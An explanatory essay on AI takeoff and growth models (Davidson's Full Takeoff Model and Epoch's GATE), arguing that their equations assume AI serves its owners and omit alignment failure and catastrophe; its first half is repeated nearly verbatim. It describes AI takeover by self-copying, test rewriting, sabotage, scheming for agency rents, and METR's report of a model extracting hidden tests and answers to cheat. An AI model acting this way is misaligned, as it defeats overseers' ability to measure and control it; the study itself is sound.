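# Why AI growth and takeoff models contain no alignment failure or catastrophe

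## What takeoff and AI growth models calculate

Economists and forecasters use models of AI takeoff and AI-driven growth to estimate how fast AI could replace human work and how that would affect the economy. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it or more. The models are systems of equations that start from quantities people can measure or at least guess, such as spending, computer chips and research effort, and calculate forward in time until machines can do all the cognitive work that people now do. The equations treat AI as an input to production, alongside labour and machinery. They have no variable for an AI system that works against its owners, so a run can end in explosive or disappointing growth but not in disaster, unless the modeller adds a disaster to the model.

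Two models show in full how these calculations work. Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code for it and later published its own Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in *GATE* (2025). Both models are compute-centric, meaning that AI capability rises with the computing power used and the efficiency of the algorithms. Both also draw on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate the computation needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

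### Production functions and automated tasks

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In GATE it reads

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where Y is world output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, F is whatever nobody can make more of (land, natural resources), and A is the general level of technology, which Epoch holds constant. T is the total of labour tasks that get done. The exponents are sensitivities: if capital grows by 1%, output grows by α per cent.

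AI comes in through T. The modellers imagine all the work in the economy as a long row of tasks, ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Up to some point in the row, which GATE labels f, both people and AI systems can do the work, and the two simply add up. Beyond that point only people can. The amounts of each task then combine into T by a formula known as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

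T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Because ρ is negative, the tasks are complements, so a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with only three nurses can care for few patients, even if it can make unlimited diagnoses.

Davidson gives a toy example, with capital left out. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The workers who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task now has twice the labour, and since AI at least matches human output on its own half, total output doubles. If AI labour then becomes practically unlimited, output rises further, until the human half holds it back. With ρ at −0.5, his best guess, that further rise is a factor of four, for a total of eight. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ), which at this value of ρ is the cube of the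 minimum. Automating 20% gives something between 1.25 and about 2. Automating 75% gives between 4 and 64. The ceiling rises without limit as x approaches one, and much of the drama in these models comes from that last stretch. (In the full model physical capital restores a ceiling. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional machines would raise GDP about sixfold.)

The value of x depends on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Effective compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten of the old ones. Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress this way, so a better algorithm and a larger data centre are interchangeable in the equations.

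More effective compute makes it possible to train AI that can do more tasks. This raises output, which leaves more to spend on chips and research, which raises effective compute again. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI describes this "automation feedback loop" as the core of the model. The Full Takeoff Model also has a shorter loop, in which AI does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

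### Distance divided by speed

Davidson measures takeoff duration as the calendar time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that firms could do it within a year if they prioritized it. "Automate" requires enough chips to run all the AI copies that would replace the workers. Both milestones depend on what AI could do, even if firms don't use it. Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, since roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion went to labour.

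The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the lower milestone to the upper one, and Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. In his central scenario, a training run of 10^32 FLOP, counted at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, yields AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and 10^36 yields AGI. He says the evidence for this estimate is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. Extrapolating from the loose relation between brain size and IQ gives about two orders of magnitude. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

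For the speed, the Open Philanthropy report breaks the largest training run into three inputs:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the inputs multiply, their growth rates add. Software and hardware improve with cumulative research spending. From historical data Davidson estimates that each doubling of past hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of past software research about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Spending jumps once investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, which he sets at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, total spending on chips doubles every three years or so, and the share of the world's chips that goes into the single largest run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Effective compute then grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first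 and about 0.4 once the share has hit the cap. Call it 0.5 on average:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude a year = 8 years

This calculation leaves out any help from AI, so it gives roughly how long takeoff would last if companies built the systems and used them only for demonstrations. The full model changes the figure twice, and a statistical exercise changes it again.

| Calculation | Takeoff duration |
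|---|---|
| Distance over speed, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, with AI automating tasks | about 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo runs | 2.9 years |

The rise to 12 comes from bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out, and the fall to 5 comes from automation. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives three CES production functions, for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. At each time step the simulation calculates the largest training run, uses it to determine how many tasks AI can do, calculates output and research progress, and passes the results on to the next step. The effects of investment and automation multiply, so if each doubles the inputs to hardware research, the inputs quadruple. Progress speeds up as the gap closes, and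 crossing it takes about two-fifths of the time it otherwise would.

A Monte Carlo analysis gives each parameter a range instead of a single best guess, draws a random value for each, runs the model, and repeats. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 runs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, a tenth lasted under 0.8 years, and a tenth lasted over 12.5 years.

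The median is far below the best-guess run of 5 years, partly because of a constraint on the draws. The gap between 20% and 100% cannot be larger than the distance from present systems to AGI, so draws in which AGI is easy to train cannot have large gaps. This lowers the typical gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median to about 4 years. The remaining year of the difference arises because many draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much of the research when takeoff begins. Davidson's personal estimate has nearly the same median, 3 years, but a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th, because he allows for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the simulation omits.

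These figures are from 2023, and I would read even the original ones as consequences of Davidson's guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, similarly says the model is valuable mainly because it makes explicit the assumptions that any takeoff prediction needs.

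## What takeoff and AI growth models calculate

Economists and forecasters use models of AI takeoff and AI-driven growth to estimate how fast AI could replace human work and how that would affect the economy. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it or more. The models are systems of equations that start from measured or estimated quantities, such as spending, computer chips and research effort, and step forward in time until AI can do all the cognitive work that people now do. AI enters the equations as an input to production, alongside labour and machinery. No variable represents an AI system that works against its owners, so a run can end in explosive or disappointing growth, but not in disaster unless the modeller adds one.

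Tom Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code for it and later published its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in *GATE* (2025). Both models are compute-centric, meaning that AI capability in them rises with the computing power used and the efficiency of the algorithms. Both also draw on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain to estimate the computation needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

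### Production functions and automated tasks

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. In GATE it reads

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

where Y is world output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, F is whatever nobody can make more of (land, natural resources), and A is the general level of technology, which Epoch holds constant. T is the total of labour tasks that get done. The exponents are sensitivities: if capital grows by 1%, output grows by about α per cent.

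AI comes in through T. The modellers imagine all the work in the economy as a long row of tasks, ordered from the easiest to automate to the hardest. Up to some point in the row, which GATE labels f, both people and AI systems can do the work, and their efforts simply add up. Beyond that point only people can. The amounts of each task then combine into T through what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

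T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

The negative ρ makes the tasks complements, so a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but only three nurses is still limited by how many patients those nurses can care for.

Davidson gives a toy example, with capital left out. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks. The workers who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task now has twice the labour, and since AI at least matches human output on its own half, total output doubles. If AI labour then becomes practically unlimited, output rises further, until the human half holds it back. With ρ at −0.5, his best guess, that further rise is a factor of four, for a total of eight. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ), which at this value of ρ is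 the cube of the minimum. Automating 20% gives something between 1.25 and about 2. Automating 75% gives between 4 and 64. The ceiling rises without limit as x approaches one, and much of the drama in these models comes from that last stretch. (In the full model physical capital restores a ceiling. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional machines would raise GDP about sixfold.)

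Effective compute drives x. It is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, and its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. If a new training method reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, each operation counts as ten of the old ones. Davidson represents every kind of algorithmic progress this way, so a better algorithm and a larger data centre are interchangeable in the equations.

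An increase in effective compute makes it possible to train AI that can do more tasks. This raises output, which leaves more money to spend on chips and research, and that spending raises effective compute again. In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI describes this "automation feedback loop" as the core of the model. The Full Takeoff Model also has a shorter loop, in which AI does part of the research that improves chips and algorithms.

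### The Full Takeoff Model: distance divided by speed

Davidson measures takeoff duration as the calendar time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. AI could readily automate a task if doing so would be profitable, firms could make the change within a year if they gave it priority, and there were enough chips to run all the copies needed to replace the people. Both milestones depend on what AI could do, whether or not firms use it that way. Davidson concedes that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of that was paid to labour.

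The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the lower milestone to the upper one. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. In his central scenario, a training run of 10^32 FLOP, counted at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms, yields AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and one of 10^36 FLOP yields AGI. The evidence is thin, and he calls the distance very uncertain. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which would make the distance about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the loose relation between brain size and IQ gives about two. He considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

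For the speed, the Open Philanthropy report breaks the largest training run into three inputs:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the inputs multiply, their growth rates add. Software and hardware improve with cumulative research spending. From historical data Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Spending jumps once investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, which he sets at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, total spending on chips doubles every three years or so, and the share of the world's chips that goes into the single largest run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Effective compute then grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude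 a year at first and about 0.4 once the share has hit the cap. Call it 0.5 on average:

4 orders of magnitude ÷ 0.5 orders of magnitude a year = 8 years

This figure leaves out any help from AI itself, so it is roughly how long takeoff would last if companies built the systems and used them only for demonstrations. The full model changes it twice, and a statistical exercise changes it again.

| Calculation | Takeoff duration |
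|---|---|
| Distance over speed, human investment only | 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model, with AI automating tasks | about 5 years |
| Median of the Monte Carlo runs | 2.9 years |

Bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out raise the figure to 12, and automation lowers it to 5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, gives three CES production functions, for goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. At each time step the simulation calculates the largest training run, uses that to determine how many tasks AI can do, calculates output and research progress, and passes the results to the next step. The gains from investment and automation multiply, so if each doubles the inputs to hardware research, the inputs quadruple. Progress speeds up as the gap closes, and crossing it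 takes about two-fifths of the time it otherwise would.

A Monte Carlo analysis runs a model many times, each time drawing a random value for each parameter from a range instead of using a single best guess. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports 10,000 runs. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, a tenth lasted under 0.8 years, and a tenth lasted over 12.5 years.

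The median is far below the best-guess run of 5 years, partly because of a constraint on the draws. The gap between 20% and 100% cannot be larger than the distance from present systems to AGI, so draws in which AGI is easy to train cannot have a large gap. This lowers the typical gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median to about 4 years. The median falls by another year because some draws make AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much of the research when takeoff begins. Davidson's personal estimate has nearly the same median, 3 years, but a wider spread, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th, because he allows for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the simulation omits.

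### GATE and its social planner

GATE addresses similar questions with a different mechanism. Its AI development module converts money into effective compute. Hardware efficiency H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of chips provides, and software efficiency S is the number of effective operations that each raw operation is worth, so a unit of effective compute costs 1/(H·S) dollars. An Nvidia H100 chip, at about $30,000, performs about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, or about 10^18 per dollar. Research spending raises both efficiencies, and an exponent allows for each gain making the next one harder. Software improvements apply to every chip already installed, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

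The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks that AI does. Below a threshold, the share stays at its starting value. Above it, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. If the threshold and full automation are four orders of magnitude apart and AI starts out doing 10% of tasks (an illustrative figure), every tenfold increase above the threshold adds 22.5 percentage points. The module also calculates the number of "digital workers" for a task by dividing the compute available for running AI on it by the compute required to match one human worker.

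The macroeconomic module feeds those workers into the production function given above and divides the resulting output between consumption and investment. Here the two models part ways. Davidson sets the growth of AI spending himself, from precedents such as semiconductor revenues and wartime munitions production. Epoch instead hands the decision to a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who chooses investment to maximise the welfare of a representative household:

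maximise ∫ e^(−(β−g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person at time t. The fraction converts consumption into utility, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. The term in front discounts the future at a rate β, offset by population growth g, and the integral runs from the present to infinity. At every moment, the planner's total spending on consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital can't exceed output. A dollar spent on chips reduces the household's consumption by a dollar today and raises it later through the loop. The planner invests until the loss today balances the later gain.

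Epoch offers add-ons for uncertainty about automation and for research benefits that investors fail to capture. It warns users that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

### The models in use now

The numbers in the Full Takeoff Model are now out of date. A later re-run, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. Those changes moved full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034, and introduces the AI Futures Model as a successor to both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model.

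That successor bases the compute requirement on AI performance on long coding tasks instead of an analogy with the brain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, revised it again in the summer of 2026. Other researchers also build on it. *TasteVal* (2026), for example, updates the model's inputs with new measurements of how well AI systems choose experiments. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, presents a simpler model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with 8 parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

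Durations from these newer models are not directly comparable with Davidson's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate of 1.5 years at full speed, measured from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Descriptions of Davidson's model also vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes it as measuring the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, but Davidson discusses that period only in passing and puts it at less than a year.

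### What the outputs can and cannot record

GATE calculates gross world product and its growth rate, consumption, the capital stock, and how investment is divided among its uses. It also calculates the size of the largest training run, the fraction of tasks automated, the split of compute between training and running AI, and the efficiency of hardware and software. The Full Takeoff Model calculates similar quantities, such as software, FLOP per dollar, training budgets, effective compute, and GDP. These models can represent an event only as a value of one of their quantities. Davidson's examples of what his framework can predict include GDP growing at 30% a year and AI whose cognitive output exceeds that of 10 billion humans. He lists AI that is superhuman at deception and "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the things it cannot predict.

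His last example is one of several outcomes that people often confuse. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a coding system is misaligned if its developers want working programs but it has learned to rewrite the tests so that broken programs pass. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, for example by copying themselves beyond their developers' reach and then keeping control of enough infrastructure that no government can switch them off. Misalignment would usually occur without a takeover.

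An accident is harm that neither the system nor anyone using it aimed at. If an AI controller cuts the power to a city's hospitals because of a faulty sensor, that is an accident, even if the controller's goal was exactly the one its operators gave it. Misuse is when a person deliberately does harm with an AI system. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report on a paper by Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from several AI companies, mentions pandemics that AI helps cause and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In such cases the system may work perfectly, and part of the danger is then that it does what its user asks. Any of the four could grow into a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control.

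The models' outputs do not include alignment failure or catastrophe, although the simulations cover the period in which these would matter most. The Open Philanthropy report states that by the end of takeoff there would very likely be AI that "could permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to". In the model, takeoff ends when the automated share reaches 100%, and GDP keeps rising. Some of the newest work does track danger as a separate quantity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, adds a monthly probability of disaster to a takeoff model built from compute, capability and safety knowledge.

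## Where the equations assume that AI serves its owners

In the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, the assumption that AI serves its owners is spread across several equations, most of them standard in growth economics. It has four parts: AI labour produces the output that people wanted, people receive the proceeds, more AI can only raise output, and no run reaches a state of ruin.

### Four conditions in the equations

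In *GATE*, the amount of work done on task i is

T_i = L_i + N_i if AI can do the task, and T_i = L_i if it cannot

where L_i is the number of people working on it and N_i the number of digital workers. One digital worker adds exactly as much as one person, and the planner decides at every moment how much compute to spend on running AI for each task. Digital workers therefore start, stop and change jobs just as the planner wishes.

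A modeller could allow for AI that does something other than what people wanted by writing L_i + θN_i, where θ is the useful share of AI's work. GATE in effect sets θ to 1. A value slightly below 1 would change little. If a tenth of AI work were useless, the economy would behave as though it had a tenth less compute for running AI. If that compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, growth would make up the loss in about five weeks.

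Suppose instead that AI sabotaged a tenth of all tasks, so that θ turned negative on them and the amount of work done on them fell by 99%. The tasks are complements, which is why a few unautomated ones can hold back growth. For the same reason, the labour total T would fall by about 72% (with ρ at Davidson's value of −0.5) before anyone could move to fill the gap.

The planner's budget determines who gets the proceeds:

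L·c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y

Here L·c is total consumption, and the other terms on the left are investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner spends every dollar either on people's consumption now or on investment meant to support their consumption later. The budget has no entry for resources that an AI system keeps or diverts. The Full Takeoff Model has no household, and its GDP is total output regardless of who receives it.

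That more AI can only raise output follows from differentiating the production function:

∂Y/∂N_i = (1−α−μ) · (Y/T) · (T/T_i)^(1−ρ)

Every factor on the right is positive, so the gain from one more digital worker shrinks as more of them work on a task but never reaches zero. GATE restrains AI in other ways. Chips cost more if the industry expands too fast, and the model also limits computing because of the heat it gives off at very large scale. Epoch calls GATE an "integrated assessment model", a label familiar from climate economics. Climate models of this kind usually include a damage term that subtracts a share of output as the planet warms, but GATE's equation for output has no such term.

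GATE does not model catastrophe. Its population grows at a fixed rate whatever AI does, and it counts the household's utility over an infinite horizon with no chance that the household dies out. Wear at fixed rates is the only thing that destroys capital and chips. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, that model's labour supply is also set from outside, so in both models the labour force would keep growing at its usual rate even if everyone died.

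Misalignment, takeover, accident and misuse break different parts of this.

| Event | Condition that fails first | What would change in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | AI labour produces the wanted output | A digital worker adds less than a person, or subtracts |
| AI takeover | The proceeds go to people | Output may keep rising while human consumption falls, and the planner no longer decides |
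| Accident | More AI can only raise output | Wider use of AI destroys some capital or kills some people |
| Misuse | More AI can only raise output | The AI does its task, and the harm falls on someone other than its user |

Misuse fits the equations best. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers gets the work he wanted, and in the equations that digital worker adds to output like any other. Any of the four events, if bad enough, would also violate the condition that a run never ends in ruin.

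### What the modellers and reviewers say

Davidson is the more open of the two about this. He suggests that the milestones his framework cannot predict, such as AI killing everyone, plausibly correlate with ones it can. His report for Open Philanthropy says, in its strongest case for a fast takeoff, that AI able to kill us if unaligned probably comes before AI that could automate every cognitive task. If so, the last part of a simulated takeoff depends on AI systems obeying owners they could kill.

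He also says that his personal estimates don't adjust for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution about catastrophe, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. He does discuss a takeover, but as something that might speed up AI's effect on the world. Human caution delays deployment, and AI well above human intelligence might remove that delay "by disempowering humans".

GATE's limitations section, which is several pages long, covers technological progress outside AI, the single measure of effective compute, the missing role of data, labour reallocation, market structure, the fixed set of tasks, and further bottlenecks such as regulations that reserve work for lawyers and judges. It does not mention misalignment. The closest passage, on market structure, notes that a social planner cannot represent firms that withhold new capabilities or rush them out, but it concerns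 how the firms behave and takes the AI's behaviour for granted.

Neither of the two add-ons to Epoch's model introduces the possibility of alignment failure or catastrophe. The add-on for research spillovers divides the research spending that the planner sees by a number ξ. If ξ is 2, the planner sees half of what it spends on research and therefore invests too little. Epoch built this to account for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their discoveries, and discusses only positive spillovers in the documentation. The add-on for uncertainty gives the planner several possible curves relating compute to automation. The curves are identical up to some point, after which all but one flatten out before reaching 100%. The worst thing the planner could learn is that AI has stopped improving, but it never learns this because Epoch stipulates that the true curve is the one that reaches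 full automation.

Users can also choose how labour responds. By default, workers move freely to the tasks that AI cannot yet do, while in the alternative setting they cannot move at all. The alternative is GATE's worst case for labour reallocation, and about as close as its settings come to representing harm from AI.

One of the reviews that Epoch AI commissioned and published, by the economist Ben Golub, does raise the objection. Golub writes that AI research carries negative externalities (costs that fall on people outside the transaction), including loss of control of weapons and biohazards, and political instability. The people who decide on research spending bear neither the full costs nor the full benefits. It is therefore "not obvious" to him that there is too little AI research, and slowing it down "may be socially good". He adds that he may have missed a mention of this in the paper,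 but that Epoch should add one if there is none. He proposes a modest change, adding taxes and subsidies to the planner's problem to see how the growth paths shift, and calls this the "lowest-hanging fruit" for follow-up work.

The other reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, researches AI systems that might work against their developers. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he objects to assumptions he considers "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance", and he finds GATE's most aggressive preset much more conservative than his median expectation. He does not mention misalignment in his written comments. Perhaps he thought it was outside the scope of a model of speed and growth, as many readers of these models would.

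### Conditional forecasts and predictions

That reading is defensible, because a forecast of the form "if AI does the work and nothing goes badly wrong, growth will look like this" is useful even to someone who doubts the condition. People planning for taxes or electricity need to know how much growth to expect if the condition holds.

GATE assumes that AI turns out well and also that its planner knows this in advance. In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch reports that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the current level, and that most of this comes before AI has produced much of value, because the expected returns are so large. A planner who saw some chance of ruin might invest less, or in different things, even in the worlds where nothing went wrong. So the forecast depends on what people believe about the danger as well as on how things turn out. Epoch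 accepts this reasoning for automation, since in its uncertainty add-on, doubts about future capabilities are enough to delay investment.

Tractability justifies some omissions better than it justifies leaving out catastrophe. GATE leaves out AI's effect on general technological progress partly because including it would make growth hyperbolic for many parameter values, with consumption rising without bound, and would make the planner's problem hard to analyse. Adding a fixed yearly chance of disaster would be simple by comparison.

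No one can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from a record of past ones, but these models already contain many quantities with almost no evidence behind them. Davidson thinks his central parameter could be anything from one to eight orders of magnitude, and Epoch describes several of GATE's key inputs as highly uncertain. Leaving a danger out of a model is also a guess, because it amounts to setting the probability of that danger at zero.

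Division of labour seems to me the most reasonable defence for leaving alignment failure out of these models. Growth economists have no special knowledge of how AI training goes wrong, and few alignment researchers could model the cost of building chip factories. Golub says that macroeconomic modelling of AI "has to start somewhere" and that explicit formulas give people something to argue about. This defence works if readers know about the omission.

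In its announcement, Epoch says that GATE "predicts" growth at 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3% a year. It also advises against treating the outcomes as precise quantitative predictions and recommends reading them as a qualitative description of dynamics that "we are likely to see play out". Even that weaker claim holds only if AI does as it is told. Epoch does warn that some results are unrealistic. With the default settings, for example, the planner immediately gives 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI development. A modeller who sees a number like that will look for the assumption behind it, but is less likely to notice that a catastrophe is missing from a chart. Because the model leaves out catastrophe, any restriction on AI also looks purely harmful.

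### Economics and disobedient workers

Economists do have a theory of workers who do not do what their employers want. In principal-agent theory, a principal delegates a task to an agent who has their own interests and often knows things the principal doesn't. The benefit the agent can extract from this position is called an agency rent. For example, a salesman collects an agency rent when he recommends the investment with the highest commission.

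Researchers have applied the theory to AI for years. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares specifying what an AI system should do with writing a contract. Contracts never cover every contingency, and the paper notes that misalignment between principal and agent is a core focus of economic analysis. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the idea to scheming, in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. It describes the result as agency loss, a gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. In the modified equation above, agency loss would be a value of θ below 1.

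Growth models also leave out disobedience by human workers. In GATE, for example, nobody shirks or steals. This omission does little harm, because economists estimate human productivity from the output of real workplaces, which already reflects shirking and theft. No comparable record exists for an economy in which AI does most of the work. GATE calculates the number of digital workers from compute, so it deducts nothing for their misbehaviour.

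Researchers dispute how large the deduction should be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue imperfect stand-ins for human goals, some systems start seeking influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse* that this fear does not fit the large literature on agency failures. He read the scenario as claiming that more capable AI would extract so much in rents that people would end up worse off than if they had never used it.

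Carlier and Davidson examined that argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk* (2020), three years before Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. They asked Christiano, who said that his scenario did not require unusually high rents, because AI systems could accumulate rents of ordinary size and use the resulting influence later. The theory measures how much an agent extracts, but not what the agent then does with it. If an employee spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer, the harm to the employer doesn't count as an agency rent.

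Even ordinary rents are not certain. Carlier and Davidson softened their wording after a commenter pointed out that competition could leave agents with none. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase competition between them, but rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. Agents could receive rents without being paid wages, for example as extra compute to use for their own purposes.

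Principal-agent theory fits accidents poorly. The post borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse ocean acidification. The machine invents a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody had ruled this out because nobody had thought of it. Nearly all principal-agent models give the principal full knowledge of what the agent could do, so, in the post's phrase, they "assume, rather than show" that there is no such danger. The same is true of GATE and the Full Takeoff Model.

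The two authors doubt that adding the missing piece would teach much. A modeller would have to specify which catastrophic actions are available and which of them the principal has overlooked, and the result would follow almost immediately. The uncertainty is about the assumptions, and the mathematics doesn't reduce it. One commenter disagreed, arguing that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow directly, and people find it useful. For growth models, I think the commenter has the stronger argument. Even an arbitrary allowance for harm would show how much the investment path depends on leaving harm out.

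The theory has other gaps when applied to AI. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too*, argues that Hanson's case depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI agents from abusing their position. Carlier and Davidson reply that if people could not enforce their agreements with AI, they would notice and stop using it. That seems right for petty fraud, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

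### Who keeps the proceeds

Agency rents would add a term to GATE's budget, for output that reaches neither the household nor the planner's investments. One reason to expect that term to stay small is that people would own the AI. Carlier and Davidson quote Hanson's comparison with slavery: most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners, and most of the wealth that AI generates could likewise go to the owners of capital. On this view, greater intelligence would not by itself make an AI rich. Christiano agrees, and says that AI would become rich through agency rents instead. If property rights hold and rents are low, GATE's budget is roughly right.

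Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, that reason to serve people weakens, and so do people's means of control, such as voting and consumer choice. This could happen even if every digital worker did exactly the job it was given. The equation for tasks would still hold, but the budget equation would gradually stop describing where the output went.

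The disagreement is largely about what keeps ownership in force. Many people have lived for generations on property without working, which favours the view that rights would survive. But people staffed the courts and police that protected this property, in states that depended on other people's labour and taxes, so the precedent covers only part of the new situation. Slavery is an awkward precedent too, since the owners' claims lasted only as long as governments enforced them. Carlier and Davidson, prompted by Hanson's advice to look for strange cases in the past, suggest that military security may be a closer analogy than employment, since guards have killed the kings they served.

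GATE can't help to settle this, because its household receives all the proceeds by construction.

### Cheating in the capability data

The assumption also affects the measurements modellers put into their equations. The AI Futures Project's successor to the Full Takeoff Model relies on AI performance on long coding tasks, and METR's time horizon is a standard way to measure that. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

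In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a system raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

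The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

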